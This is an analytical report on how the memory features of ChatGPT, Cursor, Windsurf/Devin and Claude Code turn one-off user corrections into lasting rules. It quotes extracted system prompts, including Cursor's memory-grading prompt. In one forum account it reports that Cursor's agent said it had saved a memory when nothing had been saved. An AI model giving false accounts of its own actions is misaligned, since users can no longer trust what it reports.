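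If a programmer says "skip the tests" while working on a prototype, the setting keeps ChatGPT from applying the remark to a payment feature in another project. ChatGPT can still apply it too widely within the prototype, and the setting doesn't let the programmer store a rule for urgent fixes that covers all projects.

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI also began introducing locked chats, which users open with a PIN or their device's authentication. New messages in a locked chat do not personalise regular chats, and the conversation stays in the user's account. Locking comes close to the switch zhuxioangkai requested, but it also hides the chat from the normal history and search. It doesn't undo anything ChatGPT remembered before the user locked the chat, and if the user permanently unlocks it, ChatGPT's memory may use the whole conversation.

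A more drastic control, "Delete and turn off memory", deletes the memories shown in the summary but not the chats they came from. If the user turns memory on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from those chats, so the same remark could produce the rule about exclamation marks again.

### The dispute over saved memories

Users who dislike the summary can switch back to saved memories in the settings. OpenAI calls this older option "the legacy saved memories system" in its release notes. In the thread that Deltarune started, one user worried that "legacy" meant OpenAI would eventually remove saved memories.

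Others described what they had already lost. One had used saved memories as "a lightweight configuration layer" for working rules, such as patching a draft instead of rewriting it. Another had stored writing frameworks that a simple prompt used to trigger, and complained that ChatGPT now recalled their rules only partially or not at all. The user who was worried about the word "legacy" compared saved memories to a database and the summary to a dashboard. Detailed notes on a business's stock, certification and price ranges might shrink to "the user works in jewelry".

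These complaints are mostly about forgetting, but they matter for corrections because a rule's details often define its scope. Deltarune says that summaries preserve some details, including exceptions, less reliably than saved memories do. For example, a user might save "no exclamation marks in condolence notes", and a later summary could shorten this to a preference for restrained punctuation. Background synthesis would then have overgeneralised a note that had the right scope. The thread contains no clear case of this, and users' impressions couldn't show how common it is.

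A respondent signing as Mark G. passed the complaints to OpenAI's team for review and replied that the summary "is not intended to replace Saved Memories". That is hard to reconcile with how OpenAI presents the new system. OpenAI's evaluation lists the 2025 system as saved memories plus dreaming, and the 2026 system as dreaming alone. The help page offers improved memory and legacy saved memories as alternatives, although it also lists saved memories among the sources ChatGPT may use. The separate list of saved memories still exists, but users who want to rely on it have to switch back to the legacy option.

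OpenAI also justifies the change by scale. It wants memory to work for hundreds of millions of users over several years, and presumably few of them will keep a list of notes tidy for that long. It also cut the computing power needed to run dreaming for free users about fivefold, which made it practical to offer them the new system. The user who made the database comparison objected that the limits of a free service shouldn't determine what paying customers get.

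Custom instructions, a separate setting where users write guidance for all conversations, keep the user's wording. One person in the thread found the space too small for complex rules and asked for a way to pin exact memories so that ChatGPT could not rewrite, merge or abstract them. Pinning would protect a carefully worded condition, but it would also preserve "User dislikes exclamation marks" if the user pinned that note without noticing what it left out.

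## Cursor's automatic memories and the model that graded them

In ChatGPT's saved memories, a single model fixes the draft, decides whether the user's remark is worth keeping and writes the note. Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent that reads and changes a programmer's files, split this work up for a few months in 2025. One model did the programming, another watched the chat and suggested memories, and a model using a separate prompt graded each suggestion from 1 to 5. The grader was instructed to reject one-off requests. But it graded each suggestion as worded, and a model can reword almost any one-off correction as a general rule.

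### How a memory got into Cursor

Cursor introduced Memories in version 1.0 as a beta feature that users had to switch on. *Cursor 1.0* (2025), a fan-run copy of the release notes, dates the version to 4 June 2025. According to the company's own notes, *Bugbot, Background Agent access to everyone, and one-click MCP install*, the editor stored memories separately for each project and user.

In its 2025 documentation, Cursor defined memories as "automatically generated rules based on your conversations in Chat". Most of them presumably came from what the company called a sidecar, a second model that observed the chat and extracted memories in the background. The programming agent could also store a memory itself, either when the user explicitly asked or when it noticed something that future sessions might need.

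The agent did not necessarily receive every stored memory with each prompt. In *0.51*, a Cursor forum thread named after an early version of Cursor, a staff member explained that the company kept memories on its own servers because it had to choose which of possibly hundreds to include.

Like ChatGPT's project-only memory, Cursor's project limit would keep a rule about skipping tests from applying to other projects, but the rule could still apply to later work on the same codebase.

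### What the grader had to do

The grading prompt is known only from an undated extracted copy, *Memory Prompt.txt*. The copy has unfilled placeholders where the conversation and the suggested memory belong, so it probably came from the editor's program code rather than from a model repeating its instructions. That makes misquotation less likely, but one of the placeholders could stand for further instructions that the copy doesn't show.

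The grader receives the conversation and the suggested memory, and scores how worth remembering the memory is. A worthy memory concerns programming, is specific enough to act on, and applies to future interactions. A memory of a "specific task detail, one-off request, or implementation specifics" gets a score of 1. Another criterion, marked as crucial, rules out memories tied only to the files or code in the current conversation, because a memory "must represent a general preference or rule".

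The prompt includes rated examples. A note that one function needs refactoring and an instruction to use the name "userData" in one function each get a 1. "User likes well-organized code" also gets a 1, for being vague and obvious. A note about which directories hold a project's frontend and backend code gets a 3. "Keep functions under 50 lines to maintain readability" gets a 4, and "Write tests before implementing a new feature" gets a 5.

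Before scoring a memory, the grader must explain why the memory is not among "the 99% of memories that should be scored 1, 2 or 3". The prompt does not specify what happened at each score, but Cursor probably discarded anything below 4, since only the examples rated 4 and 5 are listed as memories that should be remembered. The suggesting model could apparently decline to suggest anything, because the grader must give text such as "no_memory_needed" a 1.

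Cursor also instructed the grader to err towards low scores because the user "gets EXTREMELY annoyed when memories are graded too highly". Windsurf, a rival editor, gave its model the opposite instruction, to save memories liberally. Cursor's strictness is a safeguard. The 99% figure is a target, not a measurement, but if the grader came close to it, most one-off corrections would have failed along with nearly everything else.

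### A correction has to sound general

According to one line in the prompt, it is "especially important to capture" cases in which the user corrects the assistant or expresses frustration. This makes sense because a correction is good evidence that the agent did something wrong and might do it again. But corrections are often about one piece of code, and the other criteria exclude memories that specific.

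A correction can satisfy both demands if it is also a general rule, such as "we never use promise chaining here". A programmer's remark to "call that userData" is not a general rule, so a memory suggested from it should get a 1. The suggesting model could, however, turn that remark into "Name variables after the data they hold", which is general and fairly actionable and no longer mentions the function the programmer was looking at.

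Frustration is an odd basis for deciding what an assistant should remember permanently. Programmers are presumably most curt when something is broken and they are short of time, and their requests then may be the least typical of how they normally work.

The grader has the conversation, so a careful model might give a 1 to a suggestion that turns a one-off request into a general preference. But none of the criteria requires the grader to check whether the user expressed the preference at all, or expressed it that broadly. The prompt's only reference to wrong memories describes vague or obvious ones as the most likely to be wrong, and an overgeneralised correction can be specific.

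The output also has no field for scope. The grader returns a justification and a number, so it cannot add a condition such as "only for urgent fixes" to a suggested memory. If a memory is right in only some situations, the grader can only accept it unchanged or reject it.

### "Skip the tests" on a scale of 1 to 5

Suppose the agent starts writing tests for an urgent login fix and the programmer tells it, "skip the tests, just patch it". The suggesting model could word the memory in several ways. The scores below come from the author's reading of the extracted prompt, not from Cursor's grader.

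| Suggested memory | Likely score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the tests for this login fix | 1 | One-off request about the current code |
| User prefers not to write tests | 1 to 3 | General but rather vague, much like "Testing is important to the user", which gets a 1 |
| Skip the tests for urgent fixes | 3 or 4 | Actionable and reusable, but limited to certain occasions |
| Patch code directly without writing tests | 4 or 5 | Specific, actionable and general, much like "Write tests before implementing a new feature", which gets a 5 |

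The narrow wording rightly gets a 1, but the most damaging wording gets the highest score. The note from the original example, "User prefers not to write tests", might well fail, but because it is vague, not because it is untrue. It would be more likely to pass if a model restated it as a command.

A memory can score highly even if it includes a condition. One example with a score of 5 is a preference for the Svelte framework over React "for new UI work", and one with a score of 4 applies only to TypeScript projects. Both conditions describe a type of code, though. A strict grader could easily mistake urgency for a detail of the current task, because it depends on the occasion.

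If the programmer adds "remember this", the prompt requires the grader to score the suggested memory 5 "no matter what". As with ChatGPT, an explicit request overrides the usual exclusions, but here it also prevents the grader from rejecting the suggesting model's wording. If someone asked Cursor to remember to skip the tests for urgent fixes and the suggestion left out "urgent", the grader would still have to pass it. Users can reduce the risk by stating the scope themselves, as in "Remember to use only API X for purpose Y", an example from the forum thread *Cursor v1.2*, but the suggesting model still has to include that scope in the memory.

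### Asking the user to approve

Cursor made Memories generally available in version 1.2, released on 3 July 2025 according to *Cursor 1.2* (2025), another page on the fan site. In its official notes, *Agent Planning, Better Context & Faster Tab*, Cursor said that since version 1.0 it had "introduced user approvals for background-generated memories to preserve trust". Early beta users therefore seem to have received background memories without approving them. The notes do not mention approval for memories that the agent stored itself. According to a forum summary, also titled *Cursor 1.2*, users could edit a memory before Cursor used it.

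Asking the user for approval brings in the one person who knows what the remark meant. The programmer could add "for urgent fixes" in a few seconds, which the grader could not do. But the request was poorly timed, like ChatGPT's "Memory updated" notice. It came as a small notification, possibly in the middle of the urgent fix, when "Patch code directly without writing tests" described exactly what the programmer wanted. A background memory that the user ignored should at least have had no effect.

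### What users reported

The fullest account comes from *"Saved Memories" in Cursor and their viability?*, a forum post by someone who had used versions 1.2 to 1.4 on several computers. This user found Cursor's choice of what to capture "largely arbitrary". The agent did not always save a memory when asked, and several times it reported success when nothing had appeared in the settings. The user had accepted a few dozen memories, but most existed on only one computer, so the agent behaved differently from one computer to another.

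The same user could not tell whether memories applied to one project or everywhere, and guessed that they were global. Cursor's documentation explained the scope, but the confusion matters because nobody can sensibly approve a rule about tests without knowing where it will apply.

Other users had trouble getting memories to work. In *Memories and rules*, written about a July 2025 version, a user reported that Cursor had created two memories in a new project and that the agent "immediately ignored" both. One participant in *Cursor v1.2* had worked for more than two hours without getting a memory and wondered whether the feature was broken. It may have been, or the grader may have been so strict that it rejected every proposed memory. Another participant in that thread had turned memories off because they caused "major context issues".

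These complaints show that people used the feature for corrections. The user who started *Are my memories gone?* (2025) had created a memory every time the AI made a mistake, and saw the resulting list as a competitive advantage. But there are only a handful of complaints, they come from a forum where people go to report problems, and none is a clear case of Cursor generalising a one-off correction.

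### The disappearance in version 2.1

That user wrote because the list had disappeared. In November 2025, version 2.1 removed memories from Cursor's settings. The release notes, *Improved Plan Mode, AI Code Review in Editor, and Instant Grep*, announced the removal of another feature, custom modes, but did not mention Memories. When a user complained about both in *Custom modes and memories gone in 2.1*, the staff reply addressed only custom modes.

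Elsewhere on the forum, staff confirmed in *Are my memories gone?* that Cursor had removed the feature on purpose, and in *Memories not showing* they dated the removal to version 2.1.17. In both threads they advised users to run the "Export memories" command, which would save the notes to a file in Cursor's rule format, and then move the notes into the editor's rules. One user on version 2.1.34 replied that the command was not available.

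Staff soon gave a different account. Around New Year, the user who opened *Can't clear memories* found that the agent in version 2.2 still reported access to 32 memories, but saw no way to delete them. A staff member answered that Cursor had removed the feature but that "it still works, just without a UI". In *Memory tool dissapeared*, about a version built in January 2026, staff said that Cursor had removed only the management screen and advised typing "Delete all memories" in the chat. One user who tried this reported that the agent had no tool for it, and the agent had already told another user that the memory tool did not exist.

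A model's description of its own tools is not very reliable, but an error message in one thread is firmer evidence. In *Agents have lost access to memory capability*, posted in November 2025 about version 2.0.77, a user asked the agent to remember something and, according to the transcript, the software returned the error "Tool update_memory not found". The agent could still name older memories it had been given. Staff treated this as a recurring fault. Together, the threads suggest that some users' agents could no longer write or delete memories but still received old ones.

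This arrangement is especially bad for an overgeneralised correction, because the rule about tests still affects the agent's work but the programmer can't see it in the settings or remove it. One user had to begin every chat by telling the agent not to use its old memories. Reinstalling version 2.0.77, deleting the memories there and updating again fixed the problem.

### From a memory to a rule file

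Moving a good note into a rule file is an improvement because the programmer can read and edit it, and if the file is under version control, its history shows who changed what. After exporting their memories, the user who had kept one for every mistake decided they were "almost no different" from rule files.

In Cursor, a memory belonged to one person and one project, and it might be left out of the prompt in favor of other memories. Staff suggested moving exported memories to either User Rules or Project Rules. User Rules apply to all of a person's projects and, when entered in the settings, are available on other machines through their account, according to the help page *Rules*. A doubtful note about a prototype, if moved to User Rules, could therefore apply to every codebase the programmer works on.

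Project Rules stay with the codebase, which other people may also work on. In the documentation page also called *Rules*, Cursor recommends checking rules into git, a version-control system, "so your whole team benefits". A colleague who downloads the project then gets an instruction to skip the tests, based on a remark the colleague never heard. If the rule is set to "Always Apply", it enters every chat session without having to be selected as relevant. The rule also sits beside others that people wrote deliberately, and nothing in its wording shows that it began as a model's guess.

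Exporting to a rule file also lets the programmer supply the missing scope. If `alwaysApply` is on, Cursor includes the rule in every session. If it is off, the programmer can give a file pattern, so that the rule loads only when a matching file is in the context, or write a description that the agent uses to judge whether the rule is relevant.

A rule against writing tests for a prototype could therefore be limited to the prototype's folder. A file pattern can't identify an urgent fix, so a rule meant only for urgent fixes needs that condition in its description or text, and the agent has to recognise the urgency. If `alwaysApply` is on, Cursor ignores the pattern and the description, so even a rule limited to one folder loads every time.

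The user with several computers had already moved their memories into rule files by hand and was still struggling with this. Applying the rules to every task added text to tasks that didn't need it, and the user said that letting the agent choose "doesn't seem to work right".

### What the editor offers in late 2026

Cursor became Grok Build on 30 November 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). SpaceX had bought the company in August. The editor keeps many of its original features, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026).

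Cursor no longer appears to save memories automatically from ordinary chats. By August 2026, its documentation listed rules for projects, users and teams, along with AGENTS.md, a plain text file of instructions, but no Memories feature. The company announcements collected in Releasebot's *Cursor Release Notes* (2026) include no replacement between late September and early November. It is unclear whether the editor still loads leftover memories, since forum reports of this stop around the beginning of the year.

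Users can still create a rule from a chat, but they have to ask for it. When a user types `/create-rule` and describes the rule, the agent writes a rule file, including the settings for when the rule applies. The agent could still choose too broad a scope, but the user can now open the file and see that choice. These rules guide the agent in chat but not Bugbot, the company's code-review tool.

The documentation advises users to add a rule only when the agent keeps making the same mistake. This is a better test for one-off corrections than the one the grader applied, because it depends on whether the mistake recurs, not on how general a sentence sounds. Other advice on the same page is less cautious. It tells users to "update the rule" when the agent makes a mistake, apparently after a single occurrence. The page also advises against instructions for "edge cases that rarely apply", which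 might tempt someone to drop the condition about urgent fixes rather than keep a rule they seldom need.

The editor has other ways to reuse earlier information. *The Workshop*, a guide to version 3.7, describes how users can attach a summary of an earlier conversation to a single prompt with "@Past Chats". This suits one-off material because the summary comes back only when the user attaches it. Automations, which are agents that run repeated tasks, do keep memory files. According to the company's release notes, users can delete these files in the interface or have the automation delete outdated memories when it runs.

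Rule files can outlast the product they were written for. xAI's *AGENTS.md*, the documentation for its Grok terminal tool, lists Cursor's rules folder as one of the places the tool reads instructions from. If a programmer accepted a suggestion about tests in July 2025 and exported it as a rule that November, the Grok tool may now follow it.

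## Windsurf's instruction to save memories liberally

Cursor had a second model reject almost every suggested memory. In the code editor Windsurf, the programming agent, Cascade, also wrote the memories. Its instructions encouraged it to write plenty of them, and users could then throw out the bad ones.

Only extracted copies of these instructions are public. jl-zhang's *windsurf-prompt*, posted on 6 June 2025, shows the prompt from a Windows computer. elder-plinius's *Windsurf.md*, online by 18 June 2025, shows the prompt from a Mac. Their instructions about memory match word for word, so that wording is probably right. The description of the memory tool is less certain because it appears only in the first copy, which misspells several tool names ("create_memmory", "edit_fille").

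### What the prompt asked for

Cascade used a tool called create_memory to write notes to a database, and the software later retrieved the ones that seemed relevant. The prompt told Cascade to save important information as soon as it came up, without having to wait for the end of a task or a pause in the conversation. It also said that Cascade did not need the user's permission and did not "need to be conservative about creating memories".

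The same prompt was much stricter about other actions. Cascade was allowed to call tools only when absolutely necessary, and never to run a potentially destructive command automatically, even if the user wanted it to. Saving a memory apparently counted as harmless, but it looks harmless next to deleting a file only because its effects come later.

Windsurf's prompt justified saving liberally by warning that the context window was limited and that "ALL CONVERSATION CONTEXT" would be deleted. The warning vividly described the harm of forgetting but didn't mention the harm a wrong note can do. It was also a reason to write fuller notes, since the circumstances of every correction would be deleted along with the conversation, but the prompt used it only as a reason to write more notes.

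Saving immediately is especially risky for corrections. A programmer who says "skip the tests, just patch it" may say an hour later, "now add the tests". An agent that waited until the end of the task would see both remarks. Cascade could save a note after the first remark and would then have to notice that the second called for changing it.

The tool's description lists what to save, starting with "USER preferences" and explicit requests to remember something "or otherwise alter your behavior". Every correction asks the agent to alter its behaviour, so the second item, read literally, covers all corrections, however temporary. The list also includes code snippets, project structure, design decisions and anything else that seems important. It has no exclusions, and the Windsurf prompt has no equivalent of OpenAI's August 2025 rule against saving short-lived facts or of Cursor's grader, which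 gave one-off requests the lowest score.

### What the fields record

To save a memory, Cascade filled in seven fields. The last column below is an invented example of what it might have entered after a programmer told it to skip the tests for an urgent login fix.

| Field | Purpose | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Id | Identifies an existing memory to change or delete | (blank) |
| Title | Describes the memory | Testing preference |
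| Content | Holds the note itself | User prefers not to write tests |
| CorpusNames | Names the workspaces the memory belongs to | The web shop's folder |
| Tags | Help to filter or retrieve the memory | testing, user_preferences |
| Action | Creates, updates or deletes | create |
| UserTriggered | Marks whether the user explicitly asked for this | false |

A workspace is a folder that the user has open in the editor. Cascade had to copy the workspace's name exactly from the system prompt, so it could not invent its own scope. A tag such as "urgent_fix" might have recorded a condition, but the prompt has no instruction to write tags of that kind.

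The memory tool has no field for the task, the condition or the reason. Omitting the reason is especially wasteful because the prompt required Cascade to explain each tool call before making it. Cascade might well have written in the chat, "Since this is an outage, I'll note that you want to skip tests", and then stored only the part about tests. The content field takes free text, so Cascade could have included the outage there, but the prompt did not instruct it to.

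The UserTriggered field records whether the user explicitly asked for a memory or Cascade saved it automatically. Researchers studying ChatGPT's notes had to estimate this by searching for words like "remember". Someone clearing out old memories could reasonably start with the automatic ones, but it's unclear from the prompt whether users could see the field, or whether Cascade saw it when reading a memory back. The field also doesn't record how broadly a memory applies. If the programmer had added "remember this", the field would be "true", but the note could be just as broad.

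Before creating a memory, Cascade had to check for a related one to update instead, which reduces duplicates. But two notes on the same subject can have different scopes, so an update can replace a lasting preference with a one-off correction. Suppose the database already held "Write tests for all payment code". "Skip the tests" is related to that rule, but it would be safer to leave the rule alone, or at most add an exception for urgent fixes. The tool used the workspace and tag fields only for new memories, so any condition discovered later had to go in the title or the content.

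### Is saving really cheap?

There is a decent case for this design. A missing note means that the user has to explain something again, while an unnecessary one does little harm. According to Windsurf's documentation from April 2025, creating and using automatic memories consumed no credits, the units in which the company charged for use. The user could reject a bad note, and one that wasn't rejected would stay in one workspace, where Cascade would retrieve it only when it seemed relevant.

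Rejection is the weakest of these safeguards. In the prompt, Windsurf told Cascade that users would see its memories and could reject any that were "not aligned with their preferences". Cascade needed no permission to save, so a memory that the user ignored presumably stayed, and a programmer who never looked at the notices would have kept every memory. In Cursor, once background memories required approval, ignoring one should have kept it out.

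Reading the note might not help much either. Like ChatGPT's and Cursor's notices, it matches what the user has just asked for, so to spot a problem the programmer would have to foresee how it will affect a payment feature they request next month. Saving liberally makes this worse, because users give each note less attention as Cascade presents more of them. The documentation gives no figures on how many memories users read or rejected.

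Users could also open a list of memories later, when they had more time, but they would have to judge each memory without the conversation that explained it.

The workspace limit helps more. Like Cursor's project limit, it keeps the note about tests out of the programmer's other projects. It also confines a rule meant for one prototype to that prototype without anyone having to state the scope, but it can't confine a rule about urgent fixes to those fixes. A programmer who wants a rule to apply in every project has to repeat it to Cascade in each one or write it in the separate global rules file.

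How well the workspace limit keeps memories separate also depends on how people arrange their folders. In jl-zhang's copy of the prompt, the open workspace is a desktop folder called "random". Anyone who keeps unrelated experiments in a folder like that has one workspace, and therefore one set of memories, for all of them.

Retrieving memories by relevance helps with facts about a particular part of the code, since a note about the login page need not be retrieved during work on invoices. But a note about testing is relevant to nearly any request for new code, including the payment feature, so this filter would rarely exclude it. The prompt also told Cascade to "ALWAYS pay attention to memories". A sensible model might still write tests for code that handles money, but it would have to go against the note.

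### "One-off facts" and durable knowledge

By May 2026, Windsurf's *Memories & Rules* recommended letting Cascade remember "one-off facts" and putting durable knowledge in written rules or an AGENTS.md file. The April 2025 version had no such advice. Rules tell Cascade how to behave, and the page's example is "use bun, not npm", a choice between two tools for installing JavaScript packages. The page recommends rules for anything Cascade should reliably reuse, because teams can share them, keep them under version control and choose when they apply. A memory is available only in its own workspace, and Cascade decides when it is relevant.

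Under this division, most user preferences belong in rules, since they are durable and concern how the agent behaves. But the 2025 prompt listed them first among the things to save as memories. The two sources don't quite contradict each other, because the documentation advises users and the prompt directs the agent. They also date from about a year apart, and Windsurf may have rewritten the prompt in between. But the 2026 page still describes Cascade as automatically storing whatever it believes is useful to remember, so Cascade could save a preference as a memory even if the user follows the advice.

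"One-off" is also ambiguous. It can describe a fact that is rarely needed but stays useful for years, such as the port number of a test server, or a correction that no longer matters once the patch is finished. The documentation mentions no expiry date for memories, so a reader who took "one-off" to mean "temporary" would be saving short-lived instructions in a store that keeps them indefinitely.

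According to the page, automatic memories stay on the user's own computer and are not committed to the project's repository, its shared store of code, so a bad memory did not spread to colleagues. Windsurf suggests asking Cascade to write a rule when something is worth sharing with the team. Turning the note about tests into a rule would pass the mistake on to colleagues, as with Cursor's Project Rules.

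### What happened to the memories under Devin

Windsurf's owner, Cognition, has renamed the editor Devin Desktop after its coding agent, Devin, as announced in *Windsurf is now Devin Desktop*. The documentation also moved, but in July 2026 Cognition's *Memories & Rules* still described Cascade's memories in the same terms, including the advice about one-off facts. The editor had also gained a newer agent, Devin Local, which "does not persist memories between sessions", according to Cognition's *Controls*.

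Releasebot's *Devin Desktop Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects Cognition's announcements, dates Cascade's removal from Devin Desktop to 8 September 2026 and describes Devin Local as the only agent left in the editor. Cascade's memories may survive in Cognition's plugin for the JetBrains editors. The plugin's *Memories & Rules* page still described them in July, but that was before the removal from Devin Desktop.

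Cognition did provide a way to keep old notes, the Cascade Migration Wizard, which arrived on 29 July according to Releasebot. *Controls* advised users to run it to move their "critical memories" to *skills*, which are folders of instructions for the agent and any accompanying files. The wizard let users select items one by one and review the results, and it skipped archived memories. Memories that users didn't migrate seem to have no effect on Devin Local.

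So the change of agent cleared out many notes, because a note survived only if someone picked it. Workspace rules were treated differently. Devin Local imports Windsurf's old workspace rule files by default, according to Cognition's current guide to customising the agent. A programmer who had turned the note about tests into one of those rules would still have it without doing anything, while one who had left it as a memory would probably no longer have it.

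Migration makes a note more permanent by turning it into a skill file, which stays until a person or an agent edits or deletes it. But by default, Devin Local loads only a skill's name and description. It loads the full instructions when a request matches the description or the user types the skill's name.

create_memory had no field for such a description. Cognition tells users to be specific there about when the agent should use the skill, so "Use for urgent fixes during an outage" would fit. The programmer could also name the skill "urgent-fix" and type `/urgent-fix` when something breaks, so the agent wouldn't have to judge urgency.

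The wizard could not have worked this out from "User prefers not to write tests", because the note doesn't mention the outage. If the description came out as "Testing preferences", Devin Local would have reason to load the skill whenever it wrote code, and the old overgeneralised rule would apply again. The user can prevent this when they review the skill. The review is better timed than the original notice because it comes well after the outage, when the user may have noticed tests going missing, though they may also have forgotten mentioning tests at all.

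Cognition doesn't explain how the wizard writes descriptions or whether a migrated note keeps its workspace limit. The agent can load skills from a repository, an organisation or a user's account, so a migrated note could reach more projects or people than the original memory did.

By late November 2026, Cognition had removed the statement about memories and the advice about the wizard from *Controls*, but memories do not seem to have returned. In early December, Cognition's *Devin Local* listed rules, skills and other customisations for the agent, but no memories. Cognition's wider Devin service does have something called Memory. Its 2026 release notes mention a settings tab of that name on 6 November, but don't connect it to Cascade's old notes. In the editor, an instruction such as "skip the tests, just patch it" now appears to last only until the session ends, unless someone puts it in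 a rule or a skill.

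## Claude Code's notes from user corrections

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves memories automatically by default, while Cursor and Devin Desktop no longer seem to. *Current state of my Claude Code memory files* (2026), a programmer's account of their own notes, dates the feature, called *auto memory*, to late February 2026. Anthropic describes auto memory as notes Claude writes itself "based on your corrections and preferences".

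These notes are separate from CLAUDE.md files, which hold instructions that users write. Anthropic used to encourage people to save things to CLAUDE.md with the # key. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 2026) presented auto memory as the replacement. With auto memory, Claude usually has to judge whether the user wants something kept, which pressing the key used to show.

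### What Claude saves and what it loads

Claude sorts its notes into four types. *Feedback* notes hold the user's corrections and the approaches they have confirmed. *User* notes cover the user's role, expertise and working preferences, *project* notes cover ongoing work and decisions, and *reference* notes record where to find outside information.

Claude saves what it judges would be useful in a future conversation, and in some sessions it saves nothing. No particular phrase triggers an automatic save. Claude skips anything it could work out from the code and anything already in CLAUDE.md, but these exclusions filter out few corrections, because code rarely shows what a programmer objected to in a chat. If a user says "Skip the tests, just patch it" during an outage, Claude could save the instruction for future outages or because it mistakes it for a general preference.

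In a June 2026 copy, Anthropic's documentation page *How Claude remembers your project* listed architecture notes and debugging insights among the things Claude saved. By late November, Anthropic listed architecture and debugging fixes among the things Claude skips, so corrections are now a larger part of the feature's purpose.

Each project has its own memory folder on the user's computer. Claude Code identifies the project by its git repository, so by default its notes are limited to one project, much as Cursor's were. But users can configure several projects to share a folder, which makes a note from one available in all of them.

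The folder contains one plain text file per memory and an index called MEMORY.md. At the start of every conversation, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever comes first. Claude opens the individual files only when it thinks it needs them. If the index gets close to a limit, the software reminds Claude to keep one line per entry, move details into the individual files, and merge or drop stale entries.

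This saves space, but it can separate a rule from its conditions. Suppose the index line is "Testing: skip tests, patch directly" and the separate file explains that this was for an outage. Every new session gets the index line, but Claude may not open the file because the line already seems to answer the question. "Testing during outages: patch first" is only slightly longer and would be much safer.

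The main conversation's notes also don't normally reach the subagents that Claude Code can delegate tasks to. A payment feature could therefore have tests if a subagent wrote it but not if the main agent did, which would make it harder for the programmer to work out why tests were missing.

### Finding and removing a note

Claude Code displays messages such as "Saved 2 memories" during a session. To read the notes, the user types `/memory` and opens the memory folder, where they can edit or delete any file. The same command can turn auto memory off, and a separate setting can disable it for a single project.

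Users can edit the file directly, which is an advantage over ChatGPT's memory summary, though Claude can still revise the note later. Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a set period but keeps the memory files until the user or Claude edits or deletes them. As with a deleted ChatGPT conversation, the rule can remain after the reason for the correction is lost, unless Claude wrote the reason down.

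Claude also has instructions for clearing out its notes, though these are known only from extracted prompts. Piebald's *Claude Code System Prompts* (2026) indexes prompts taken from the 22 June 2026 version of the program that Anthropic distributes. One entry instructs the agent to check memories against the current files and delete any that conflict. This should work well for a note naming a file that someone has since renamed. A note such as "User prefers not to write tests" is harder to disprove, because even a repository full of tests doesn't show that this user likes writing them.

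Other entries describe "dream" passes, much like OpenAI's background synthesis. In one, an agent merges updates from recent logs and transcripts into the memory files. In another, it deletes stale notes and combines duplicates. Merging notes could lose the circumstances of a correction, as rewriting ChatGPT's summary could. Piebald's summaries do not show whether the full prompts include safeguards against this. Not every prompt in the program is active in every session.

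### An explicit request does not settle everything

When a user asks Claude to remember something, such as "always use pnpm, not npm", Claude saves it to auto memory. To put the instruction in CLAUDE.md, the user has to ask for that or edit the file.

In the extracted prompts for ChatGPT and Cursor, "remember this" overrode the usual exclusions. In Claude Code's prompts, at least in June 2026, the exclusions still applied to such requests. Piebald lists an instruction naming kinds of information that Claude should not save "even when the user asks". In extracted copies from the spring, the exclusions include temporary details of the current task. If a user asks Claude to save a list of recent code changes, Claude is supposed to ask what was surprising about them and save that part.

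The exclusion of temporary information gives Claude a reason to hesitate over "skip the tests, just patch it, and remember this". Claude could treat the instruction as a detail of the current patch, or ask what the programmer wants to keep. However, the exclusion doesn't help with a request that is clearly meant to last but is worded more broadly than the user intends.

### Recording the reason and the conditions

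The extracted prompts from spring 2026 instructed Claude to begin a feedback note with the rule, then add a "Why" line giving the user's stated reason and a "How to apply" line saying when and where the rule applies. The stated purpose was to let Claude judge unusual cases instead of following the rule blindly. Anthropic's documentation doesn't prescribe a format for these notes.

*Current state of my Claude Code memory files*, from May 2026, shows the same form in use. Its template also starts with a one-line description, which Claude later uses to decide whether the note is relevant.

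It is unclear whether the newest models still receive this instruction. In a July post, Anthropic reported removing more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. The post doesn't specify what happened to the form for feedback notes, and coding evaluations might not detect a note with the wrong scope.

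As a bare rule, the invented correction about tests might become "User prefers not to write tests". If the programmer had said "skip the tests, just patch it, production is down", a note in the spring 2026 form could look like this:

> Skip the tests and patch directly when production is down.
>
> **Why:** Production was down on 3 March and the programmer wanted the login fix out quickly.
>
> **How to apply:** Do this only during an outage. Write tests as usual for other work, including later changes to the login code.

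The bare rule could leave next month's payment feature without tests. With the longer note, Claude can see that the preference depended on an outage and that nobody has mentioned one now. "Because production is down" describes a temporary state, so Claude can tell that the rule lapses once production is back up. Claude Code also records when Claude wrote certain memory files, including those that start with a header like the one in the template, so a later session can tell how old the note is even if its text has no date.

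A recorded reason also helps in cases the note doesn't mention. If the website is running but customers can't pay, the reason for hurrying still applies, even though this isn't quite "production is down". Claude could sensibly patch first. If the website is down and a colleague asks for a new reporting page, the outage doesn't justify skipping tests for that page.

Even this careful note covers future outages, which the programmer never mentioned. A form with a space for conditions makes it easier to write a limited rule but doesn't help Claude decide whether the correction should become a rule.

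### When the reason is a guess

In the original example, the programmer said only "skip the tests, just patch it". If Claude has to fill in a "Why" line, it may supply a reason the programmer never gave. "The project is a prototype" would limit the rule to one project, while "the user finds tests slow" would extend it to nearly everything. The rule's scope then depends on a guess, which a later session can't distinguish from something the programmer said.

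The extracted instructions tell Claude to record the user's own reason, which should discourage it from making one up outright. But a strong preference also counts as a reason, so Claude could write "Why: the user prefers quick patches", which fills in the field without limiting when the correction applies. It would be better to record "no reason given" and quote the correction, or to ask the user, "Is this just for the outage?"

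One example in the spring prompts doesn't follow the form very well. A user tells Claude to stop summarising its work at the end of every response, because they can read the diff, which shows what changed in the code. The example note records that the user wants terse responses without summaries at the end. The words "every response" justify recording a lasting preference, but the note leaves out the user's reason and adds a general preference for terseness. If Claude later spends an hour investigating a bug without changing any code, there will be no diff to read, and the user may well want a summary.

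In another example, the note includes the user's reason. The user objects to "mocking" the database (replacing it with a stand-in) in some tests, because mocked tests had passed before a real database update failed. The note requires a real database for integration tests, which check how parts of a system work together, and mentions the earlier failure. This rule is also broader than the user's correction, which was about "these tests", but the reason supports the broader rule.

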